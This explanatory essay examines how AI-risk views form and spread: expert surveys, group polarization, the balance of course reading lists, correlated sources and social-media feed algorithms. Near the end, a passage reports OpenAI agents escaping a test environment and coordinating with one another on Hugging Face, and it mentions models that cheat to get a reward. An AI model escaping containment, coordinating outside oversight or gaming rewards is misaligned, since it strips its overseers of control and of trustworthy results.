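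Owen's colleagues could use the same data to argue the opposite. The safety researchers knew less than other respondents about some machine learning concepts, especially Markov random fields, networks that represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Experts who knew more about Markov random fields were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about (correlation 0.28). Familiarity with instrumental convergence had no significant relationship with that belief. A sceptic could conclude that people worry about AI because they don't know enough machine learning. Field made many comparisons, and some correlations of this size can arise by chance, so both his explanation and the sceptic's should be treated with caution.

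If unfamiliarity causes low concern, reading about the risk should raise concern. Field tested this by randomly assigning each respondent one of four texts that took less than five minutes to read. Three were a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mostly about other technologies; and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading.

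Their views moved slightly toward concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect, and the texts about catastrophe were no more persuasive than the *WIRED* article. He takes this as a sign that the experts hold firm and coherent worldviews. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so he could have detected only a fairly large difference between texts. The reading also took only five minutes, while Ruth's course lasted eight weeks. And none of the texts argued that the risk is low, so the experiment can't show whether worried experts would have been equally hard to persuade.

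Some of the comments suggest that readers rejected the argument for reasons other than unfamiliarity. One reader, who understood the argument, objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph. By the same logic, the reader wrote, computer chips would keep shrinking until their transistors were smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. Someone worried about AI risk could reply that a trend can reach a dangerous level without continuing forever, but reading more about safety terms wouldn't settle that disagreement.

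### How pooling arguments makes a group more extreme

*Group polarization* is the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after discussing them together. Psychologists have known about it since the 1960s. Brauer (1995) describes a 1969 experiment in which French students began with a favourable opinion of President de Gaulle and an unfavourable one of Americans. After talking among themselves, they held both opinions more strongly.

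The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained this with *persuasive arguments theory*. They proposed that people form a view from the arguments they know, and that each member of a group knows only some of the available arguments. If the members lean the same way, most of the arguments they share will favour that side, and everyone will learn new reasons for what they already believed.

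Suppose Ruth and four friends from her course meet to discuss AI risk. Each knows three arguments that the risk is high, and all fifteen are different. Each also knows one argument that the risk is low, but they all know the same one because they learned it in the course's week on objections. After they have shared everything, each knows fifteen arguments that the risk is high and still only one that it is low. Nobody has hidden an argument or pressured anyone else, and they all know more than before.

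If each friend had known a different objection, the group would have pooled fifteen arguments for and five against. That is still three to one, so the friends would have become better informed but had no reason to become more extreme. They polarize in this example because their objections overlap.

*Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) uses a simple formula to turn such counts into opinions. Each argument for a position scores +1, each argument against it scores −1, and a person's opinion is the average. In the last row of the table, Ruth's group then meets a group of Owen's colleagues who have fifteen arguments for a low risk and one for a high risk, none of which Ruth's group already has.

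| Situation | For high risk | Against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each friend before the discussion | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After pooling, same objection | 15 | 1 | 0.88 |
| After pooling, different objections | 15 | 5 | 0.50 |
| After meeting Owen's colleagues | 16 | 16 | 0.00 |

Real arguments differ in strength, and one good objection can outweigh fifteen weak reasons. The example also assumes that people accept every argument they hear. Still, there are reasons to expect this kind of overlap in practice. A course can teach everyone the same few objections, while its graduates later read about different dangers. In Owen's department, everyone may have seen the same screenshot of a prediction of doom, while each person has run into different technical obstacles and can explain why those obstacles will slow AI down.

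Even the group with different objections remains biased. If the whole argument pool contains equal numbers of arguments for low and high risk, the group's three-to-one ratio is still far from balanced. Discussion can only spread arguments that at least one member has already heard.

### How well the theory holds up

The theory requires new arguments to move people more than familiar ones. Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, asked people to rate arguments about choice dilemmas, short stories in which someone must decide whether to take a risk. People found arguments that were both valid and new to them more persuasive than those that were valid but obvious or new but invalid. When other participants read a set of valid arguments, their views moved in the direction of the new ones. This would explain why the objection that all five friends know doesn't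 restrain them, since they had already taken it into account before they met.

Mäs and Flache ran an experiment much like the example of the five friends. They asked groups of eight people where to build an imaginary leisure centre on a line between two towns. Half of each group started with two arguments for town A and one for town B, and the other half with the reverse. As with Ruth's friends, people on the same side had different supporting arguments but the same opposing argument. Participants exchanged messages with the three people on their own side, one at a time, and then with the four on the other side.

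When participants could send arguments, the two sides moved apart during the first three exchanges. Polarization rose by about 1.7 points per exchange on an opinion scale from −50 to +50. Once participants began hearing from the other side, it fell by about 2.75 points per exchange, which more than undid the rise. When participants could see each other's opinions but no arguments, talking to their own side did not polarize them. The split therefore seems to have come from the arguments people heard, and hearing opposing arguments reversed it.

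The experiment's conditions favoured the theory. Nobody had a stake in the leisure centre or a reason to distrust the other side. The researchers also excluded six of their eighteen sessions, leaving 96 people, because too many participants in those sessions had not started with the intended opinion. Ruth and Owen's colleagues would start with much stronger views, and perhaps with warnings about each other's motives, so exchanging arguments might achieve less.

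Mäs and Flache also simulated groups of twenty people who learned arguments from one another and forgot old ones. Lasting splits became common only when people strongly preferred partners who agreed with them. When the preference was weak, every group ended in consensus, because someone eventually picked up an argument from the other side and passed it on to allies. This suggests that a few people with contacts in both camps could make a large difference. But the simulated people accepted any argument they heard, whereas members of an echo chamber would dismiss an argument from the other side instead of passing it on.

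Groups can also become more extreme through what psychologists call *social comparison*. People may want to impress the group, so when they find out which way it leans, they move a little further in that direction. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that social comparison starts the shift and that arguments then make it easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, that arguments alone were an adequate explanation.

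*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* tested the two explanations with 455 undergraduates. The researchers put two opposing subgroups in each group. If people mainly wanted to match their own side, the subgroups should have moved apart during discussion. If arguments mattered most, they should have moved together, since each side would hear reasons it hadn't considered. The subgroups moved much closer together. The usual group polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison. The subgroups moved together less on popular topics, which fits the argument-based explanation because people have already heard most of the arguments. Someone who has followed the AI risk debate for years may therefore move less in a mixed discussion than a newcomer would.

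Not every test has supported the theory. In *Silent minority*, participants read six negative and three positive pieces of information about Donald Trump before joining an online chat where the majority disliked him. Some participants saw the others discuss information from that list, and some saw them discuss new information. The new information was not more persuasive. Most people have already heard a great deal about Trump, so little of it may have felt new to them.

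Brauer reports that people also become more extreme when they state their view repeatedly and when members of a group repeat one another's arguments. If so, Ruth's friends could keep becoming more worried after running out of new things to say.

A group's average can also rise simply because a dissenter gives in to the majority. If four friends have a p(doom) of 40% and one has a p(doom) of 5%, the average is 33%. If the fifth friend gives in, the average rises to 40%, although nobody has gone beyond what the most worried members believed at the start. Pooling arguments can push the whole group past 40%, so a researcher has to look at individual answers as well as the average to tell the two processes apart.

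### Experiments with like-minded and mixed groups

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. In small groups with people from their own city, they discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. In an earlier version of the paper, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) also report that members of each group agreed with one another more after talking, while the gap between the two cities widened.

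Because views in the two cities moved in opposite directions, a general change of mood can't explain the result. But the experiment had only 63 people. It also had no groups that mixed people from both cities, so it can't show how much of the change came from being with like-minded people and how much from time spent thinking about the issues.

A much larger study, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), included both kinds of group. In online groups of three, 1,173 Americans discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, or letting police use live facial recognition. The researchers measured how far each person's view was from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3. In groups where everyone leaned the same way, the average rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion.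 In groups with people on both sides, it went from 1.92 to 1.96, a change small enough to be chance.

Li and colleagues set out to study whether reflecting with a chatbot beforehand improves discussion, and they compared one-sided and mixed groups only after collecting the data. They also didn't assign people to these groups at random. They tried to put opponents together, but for two of the policies they couldn't recruit enough people on the less popular side. As a result, more than half of the groups on public broadcasting were one-sided, so whether a group was mixed partly depended on its subject. The difference between one-sided and mixed groups remained after adjusting for subject and people's starting views. One-sided groups became more extreme whether or not their members had used the chatbot, and using it did not clearly reduce the effect.

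A *deliberative poll* does more than mix people. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants briefing materials that present both sides, and place them in groups with trained moderators. Participants also question experts who disagree with one another, then answer the survey again. If persuasive arguments theory is right, the balanced briefing should matter a lot, because it can give people objections that nobody in their group knew.

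*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment inside a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. Half discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half started with the airport. Halfway through, each half had discussed only one topic, so the researchers could compare the two and separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reading the materials or preparing to attend. Discussion changed views on revenue sharing much more than views on the airport, which was already a prominent local issue. The theory would predict this if people had fewer new arguments to hear about the airport.

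Deliberative polls show that discussion doesn't have to push people toward the view they started with. PoliSciData's *Deliberation Shifts Views in US Fiscal Policy Groups* describes a large randomised deliberation whose results also challenge the idea that small groups polarize as a rule. But a deliberative poll differs from the Colorado groups in its briefings, moderators and mix of participants, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters most. The answer would matter to Ruth because she could add a balanced briefing to her group's next meeting far more easily than she could recruit two of Owen's colleagues.

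### Whether AI risk communities polarize

Nobody appears to have measured group polarization in an AI risk community. Field surveyed individuals once and did not observe them in discussion. The survey at the Harvard event measured views before and after, but the audience had come to hear a talk. Forecasting researchers have organised structured exchanges, but those had concerned and sceptical people argue with each other, rather than like-minded people talk among themselves. Sempere's impression that people raised their estimates after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area is consistent with group polarization, but also with social pressure or better access to evidence.

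Research on other subjects doesn't fill the gap. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) found that nearly a third of the studies it covered linked echo chambers to polarization. But most of the research was correlational, so it doesn't show whether like-minded company makes people more extreme or whether people who are already extreme seek it out.

It is also unclear how often discussions of AI risk are completely one-sided. In the earlier example of attrition, a community ended up with 130 believers and 44 doubters who had stayed to argue. If its members formed random groups of five, about three quarters of the groups would contain at least one doubter. If those doubters spoke up, the Colorado pattern would be less likely than the attrition figures suggest. But if members chose their own groups, or if doubters kept quiet to avoid the kind of reaction Barnett describes, most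 discussions could still be one-sided.

Course organisers could test this at little expense. Before the first meeting and again after the last, they could privately ask participants for their p(doom) and every argument they know on each side. Some participants would need to do the same reading without meeting, since otherwise the reading could explain any change. If participants' first lists contain different reasons for worry but the same few objections, persuasive arguments theory predicts that their discussions will make them more worried. If their objections are as varied as their reasons for worry and they still become more worried, the organisers would have to look for another cause, such as repetition or a wish to fit in.

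Owen's department would be harder to study. His colleagues have never signed up to discuss AI risk, and their views may come from a remark at lunch or a joke in a group chat. There is no first meeting, so nobody could survey them beforehand.

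## What reading lists and courses include and leave out

Most of the arguments that participants bring to a course discussion come from the reading list, so whoever compiles it decides which arguments the whole group will have in common. Their choices depend partly on what the course is for.

Many people take BlueDot Impact's free online course *AGI Strategy* as their introduction to AI safety. BlueDot, which has trained about 12,000 people, offers the course as "a launchpad for your AI safety career", and an AI safety expert leads every discussion. On the page for a later course, *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot says it runs a talent pipeline. Its staff look for promising participants and introduce them to people who are hiring. When BlueDot planned its courses, it wrote that people should debate how thick each layer of defence against AI should be, not whether the layers are needed.

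These aims explain much of what the course leaves out. A course for firefighters doesn't spend a week on whether fires are rare, and leaving that out isn't deceptive. But BlueDot also promises that participants will leave with an opinion on which threats matter, and someone like Ruth may also form a p(doom). The omitted material is important to both judgments.

Owen's degree also has a purpose, which is to train people to build models. An argument about extinction has no obvious place in it, so he could finish the degree without a single reading on the subject.

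Some compilers tell readers about their preferences. The *AI Futurism Reading List* from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, warns that the selection reflects the compiler's "opinionated views" and concentrates on topics his employer works on.

### How the order of readings affects an objection

BlueDot revised its introductory course during 2026. The earlier version had no part devoted to objections. The new outline has one called "Examining the objections", which comes after sixteen other parts, including whole units on the race to build AGI, the speed of progress and the ways AI could cause harm. By then participants have had most of the course to get used to the case for worry. However, the next part asks for their own assessment of the situation, so the objections will be fresh in their minds when they write it.

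The order of readings matters more when a reader meets the reply to an objection before the objection itself. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire found that people who had read a weak attack on one of their beliefs, along with a refutation, better resisted a stronger attack later, an effect he called inoculation. His experiments used beliefs that hardly anyone had heard questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, so the effect could be smaller for a disputed subject like AI.

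A reader could easily be inoculated against the sceptics in this way. Yoshua Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* presents objections in order to answer them. Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has often debated the sceptic Yann LeCun and knows the opposing case well, but someone who reads his essay first will think LeCun's arguments have already been answered when they meet them later. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* is better to read first because its main purpose is to find weaknesses in the argument for risk, although it too comes from an organisation that studies AI risk.

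The same thing can happen in the other direction. A course at Aalborg University in Denmark covers *AI as Normal Technology* before Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence soon. One of its discussion questions calls his perspective "more alarmist", so students have a label for his view before they have studied it, but the question also asks them to consider whether the "normal technology" view underestimates sudden progress.

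### Counting the readings on two lists

A reader can check a list by counting its readings, using rules simple enough for someone else to repeat. The count includes each title once, even if it appears in two places, and separates required readings from optional ones. The reader can then sort the readings by the conclusion or subject each title suggests, with a separate category for titles that compare opposing views. Titles are a crude guide, so a second person would probably sort a few differently.

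The earlier 2026 version of BlueDot's course is a good candidate because its reading lists are public. The table covers ten of its sections: one from *Unit 1* (the race to AGI), three from *Unit 2* (AI progress), three from *Unit 3* (threats), and three from *Unit 4* (defences). The table leaves out several others, including those on pandemics and on people gradually losing influence to AI.

| What the title suggests | Core | Optional |
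|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress or danger | 14 | 5 |
| Defences and policy | 8 | 18 |
| Background | 4 | 1 |
| Comparison of opposing views | 3 | 2 |
| Slower or more limited progress | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 29 |

The three plainly sceptical readings, "The case for multi-decade AI timelines", "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" and "GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent", are all optional and all in one section of *Unit 2*. In another BlueDot course, an essay on why transformative AI is "really, really hard to achieve" is also optional. Busy people skip optional readings, so they are less likely to read these arguments than their place on the list suggests.

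The core readings acknowledge disagreement. One sets out the common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. But *AI as Normal Technology* is not among the 58 titles, so a participant who read everything in these sections would learn where Narayanan and Kapoor agree with their opponents without reading their own argument.

The three sceptical readings are also all about how far and how fast AI will advance. None of the 58 titles suggests an argument that very capable AI would be easy to control. An article on how real the risk of AI bioterrorism is might reassure some readers, but about a different danger.

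That missing argument is the main subject of a sceptical list, SE Gyges's *Against Doom & Pause AI*, which recommends 17 pieces against the view that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that the only rational response is to ban it. By the same rules, eleven are mainly about whether people can align AI, five are about policy, and one is about why arguments for doom are persuasive. None makes the case for worry. Gyges chose pieces that seemed correct, and says so at the start.

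The list also draws on few authors. Ten of the 17 pieces are blog posts by Beren Millidge, a co-founder of the AI company Zyphra, and two are by Gyges. The other five come from four sources, including Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* did much to start people worrying about AI. Gyges dates few of the pieces but says Millidge wrote his posts in the last few years.

BlueDot's public lists don't give authors or dates, but some of the readings are easy to trace. Three of the 29 core readings are by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, all from 2025. Richard Ngo's *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) is a talk based on research he did at OpenAI. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought wrote the reading on AI-enabled coups in 2025, and Adam Jones of BlueDot wrote the explanation of AI alignment. Tim Urban, a popular blogger, wrote the oldest of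 these pieces in 2015. BlueDot's authors are more varied than Gyges's, but several work in or near the field the course recruits for.

The count also depends on how a compiler defines the subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine, in *What Is AI Safety?*, the simple idea that AI safety covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Under that definition, an AI safety course would include biased hiring software. None of the 58 titles mentions discrimination, so a participant could finish these sections without learning what ethics researchers object to.

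### Why ten readings can be worth fewer than two

Agreement among readings is weaker evidence if their authors trained together, read one another's drafts or relied on the same forecast, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes. A statistical formula gives the number of independent sources that would be as informative as those readings.

Suppose *n* readings each give an estimate of the same quantity, such as p(doom), and all are equally reliable. Write *s²* for the variance of each estimate's error, a measure of how far it tends to miss. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the estimates has an error variance of *s²/n*. If the errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance is larger, at *s²*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Dividing *s²* by this amount gives the effective number of sources:

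*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For ten readings with a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 divided by 5.5, or about 1.8.

| Average correlation | 10 readings are worth | 100 readings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of readings gives more information than two independent ones. Ruth would learn more from two unconnected writers than from a hundred equally reliable writers in the same circle.

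The formula also applies to Gyges's list. Suppose the errors in Millidge's ten posts have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, and every other pair on the list has a correlation of 0.2. The average over all 136 pairs is about 0.4, so the 17 pieces are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones. Gyges tried to avoid overlap but admits that the last two pieces, both by Gyges, partly repeat the others.

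These correlations are invented, and nobody appears to have measured real ones for writing on AI risk. The formula also treats each reading as an estimate, but a second essay by the same author can contain an argument new to the reader, even if it adds little evidence that the author is right.

Sources that share an assumption can all be wrong in the same way, and BlueDot's teachers sometimes point out such assumptions. *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, a unit in one of its courses, warns participants that most of what they have read assumes the problem is control, meaning who does what with AI, and directs them to an author who questions that assumption.

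Taking a second course may not help much either. TAISI, a group in Toronto, notes that its reading list is almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum* advertised two groups that would work through BlueDot's readings but had no connection to BlueDot. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has its own programme but devotes no week to objections. Sceptical sources can be just as concentrated. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety* is a page of posts from their newsletter, and they wrote many of the posts themselves.

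### Whom people in the field rely on

In October 2022, Sam Clarke, an AI governance researcher, ran a survey that gives some idea of how much people in the field depend on the same sources. He asked users of LessWrong and an effective altruism forum whose views they relied on most when judging how soon advanced AI would arrive. They could rank up to three choices. Among the 91 respondents, the two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had written a long forecast of AI timelines.

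People who answer "myself" may still be relying on others. One person who thought they had probably given this answer later said that their view had come at least as much from the people around them as from evidence. A commenter on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) similarly argued that what people take for technical evidence is "nearly always disguised testimonial evidence". When an expert explains why AI is ten years away, the listener may think the reasons persuaded him when he simply trusted the expert. Clarke replied that he had often done this himself.

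Anyone could take the survey, so the 91 respondents may not be typical, and one reader was surprised by how many different people the respondents had named. The survey also asked about timing, not danger. No newer survey appears to have repeated the question. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in the field estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, and their median estimate was 25%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, those 59 estimates carry about as much information as two independent ones.

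Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community forms by examining its forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. As an example, they imagined a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and keeps up with safety research through the community's forums. They also pointed to the role of money, especially the grants that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded in 2022 before his company went bankrupt.

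Their description fits BlueDot's account of its own work. But they chose not to study AI ethics researchers or other critics in depth, so they can't show that the community concerned about AI risk is more closed than its critics. The study gives readers reason to expect correlated errors in that community, but it doesn't show whether the community's conclusion is one of them.

Nobody appears to have published a formal reply. A later Transformer article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, accepts part of the criticism. It suggests that by building their own intellectual community, safety researchers avoided academia's problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

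Critics of the field share sources too. Ahmed discussed the study on the Tech Policy Press podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, and the same outlet later published *Contesting AI Safety*, an essay that draws on the study. If Owen read all three, he might mistake them for separate critiques, though much of what he had read came from one study.

### Readings that have gone out of date

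A reading can stay on a list long after the technology has changed. BlueDot's core readings include Urban's 2015 piece *The AI Revolution*, which suggests that AI could improve itself rapidly from human level to superintelligence. Gyges points out that before 2022, people discussing AI risk often imagined this happening to "a brain in a box in a basement". Training a modern system takes far more computing power and electricity than a basement could supply, so anyone whose worry depended on that picture should now worry less. The objection doesn't apply to a company that uses AI to speed up its own research in large data centres, and Gyges concedes that more efficient computers or algorithms could weaken it.

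Some older readings describe systems that today's leading models hardly resemble. An earlier BlueDot unit on alignment listed OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which simple agents learned a game by trial and error and found ways to exploit flaws in its simulated physics. Language models learn first from human writing, so a reader can't assume they will behave like those agents. But developers now also train language models by trial and error, and a newer BlueDot unit includes more recent support for the same concern, in a reading on models that cheat to get a reward.

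Sceptical readings can date even faster, because many rest on something AI couldn't do when they were written. "GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent" takes its title from a model released in August 2025, when AI agents were doing less than many people had predicted. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and coordinated with one another on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card* now teaches participants to compare an independent investigation of the incident with OpenAI's own account. Someone who had read only the 2025 essay would underestimate what agents can do.

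The oldest of BlueDot's three sceptical readings has held up better. In "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", from 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a system improving itself would keep running into bottlenecks in the world around it. Better models don't refute this, because his claim was about what slows progress, not about a task that AI would never manage.

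## What recommendation feeds and chatbots do to exposure

Unlike a course reading list, a social media feed is different for each person and changes whenever they open the app, so two people could spend a year reading about AI on the same platform and see few of the same posts. Chatbots tailor their output even more closely, because each answer responds to one person's question.

### How a feed selects posts

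X publishes code for its main feed, For You, and released a new version in May 2026. According to the description supplied with the code (X, 2026), when someone like Owen opens the app, the system looks up the accounts he follows and the posts he has recently liked, shared or replied to. It then gathers candidate posts, some from accounts he follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble those he has engaged with. It discards duplicates, old posts, posts he has already seen and anything from accounts he has blocked or muted.

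A model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, then estimates how likely Owen is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. These include liking the post, replying to it, following its author and blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of liking × probability of liking) + (weight of replying × probability of replying) + …

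Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The posts with the highest scores go into the feed.

The table shows three candidate posts for Owen's feed. The probabilities and weights are invented. The weights are 1 for a like, 5 for a reply, 4 for a repost and −10 for marking a post "not interested".

| Post | Like | Reply | Repost | Not interested | Score |
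|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a prediction of doom | 10% | 2% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.27 |
| Colleague's new paper | 8% | 1% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.19 |
| Careful case for worry | 3% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05 |

Owen sees the joke first and may never scroll down to the careful case. Ruth has liked many posts like the careful case, so the predicted probabilities for her might be 12%, 2%, 4% and 0.2%. The post would then score 0.36 and appear near the top of her feed.

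The formula doesn't measure whether a post is true or whether its argument is new to the reader. X estimates a single probability for replies, so an angry reply counts the same as a grateful one. The system lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, but no step X describes checks whether different authors are making the same argument.

Whatever Owen does next becomes part of his history. If he likes the joke, similar jokes will probably score higher tomorrow. If he follows its author, that person's posts become candidates for his feed every day. Each click therefore changes which arguments he is likely to see later, though he usually doesn't think of it as a choice about what to learn.

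He can also push the feed in the other direction by marking what he doesn't want. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that the formula Twitter released in 2023 gave negative feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds this way. But platforms often adjust such weights. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists several larger changes that Musk has announced, including the switch to a lightweight version of Grok. An experiment on X therefore tests only the feed as it was at the time.

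### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In an experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active users in the United States to stay on one feed or the other, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the For You feed.

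The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning the algorithm on for people who had it off and turning it off for people who had it on. The table shows each effect in percentage points, compared with people who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Turning it on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Giving priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
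| Calling the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Following a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant except the one for following activists, but none of the effects of turning it off are significant. Three times as many people took part in the comparison for turning it off, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference.

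Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small shift that would take someone from the middle of a group of a hundred past about five others. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

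The researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations supplied about 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, and the average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes.

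People who turned the algorithm on also began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why the effects ran in only one direction, since someone who follows an activist the algorithm promoted will keep seeing that activist's posts after switching to a chronological feed. To check this, they looked at what people's chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts for those who had turned the algorithm on than for those who had left it off.

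The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the experiment compared users who had chosen a chronological feed with users who had mostly kept the default, rather than turning the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. The researchers adjusted for factors such as age and education, but people who choose their own settings may also differ in personality, such as how much control they like to have. The shift in opinion also seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, so the feed may have mainly influenced people who were already open to its message.

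Changing a feed setting doesn't change whom a user follows. Suppose Ruth first read about AI risk on X in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation was in the news, and followed ten people whose posts the algorithm had shown her. If she switches to the chronological feed in December, she will still see posts from all ten. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) likewise models a chronological feed as only redistributing users' attention among accounts they already engage with. To see different arguments, Ruth would have to change whom she follows.

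### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found that large changes to a feed had little effect on opinions. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. After three months, their political attitudes and knowledge had not changed significantly.

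Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of a bubble more directly, first by measuring what American adults saw on Facebook. One-sided feeds were common. The median user got about 50% of their content from sources that shared their political leaning and 15% from sources on the other side. Near-total bubbles were uncommon, with about a fifth of users getting more than three quarters of their content from their own side.

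For three months around the same election, the researchers ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in some users' feeds. Such posts made up 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% for the control group. The study detected no change in any of eight measures of attitudes among its 23,377 participants. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, and users saw only modestly more from the other side. Someone who mutes people she agrees with may therefore not see many more opposing views.

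Meta's own researchers took part in these studies, but under the agreement the company could not block publication.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some participants got a balanced set, with two on each side, and others got a slanted set, with three of the four on the same side as the video they had just watched.

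The slanted recommendations led people to choose a larger share of videos from their own side, by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Their opinions on the issues hardly moved, with only two significant shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting video had a clearer effect on people with moderate views, who had not chosen it. If the same holds for videos about AI, the first one a newcomer sees could matter more than whether the next few recommendations are balanced.

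Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects that build up over months. The researchers also chose prominent political issues, and suggest that opinions may be easier to change on subjects people have thought about less.

### Changing which posts rise to the top

Other researchers have altered the algorithmic feed itself. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved those posts far down some users' feeds, cutting their exposure to them by 91%, and added more of them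 to other users' feeds.

After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Each effect is about as large as three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. Nearly three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so people's impressions are a poor guide to whether their feed has changed.

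*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five other ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months. One raised posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Another replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, and another added stories from 95 news sources. Taken together, the five methods reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees, but had no detectable effect on how much people knew about the news.

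That last result is discouraging for someone trying to correct an information diet. A friendlier feed might make Owen less scornful of people who fear catastrophe, but he might not learn any of their arguments from it. It could still help if scorn keeps him from listening, as it would in an echo chamber.

### Why the results differ

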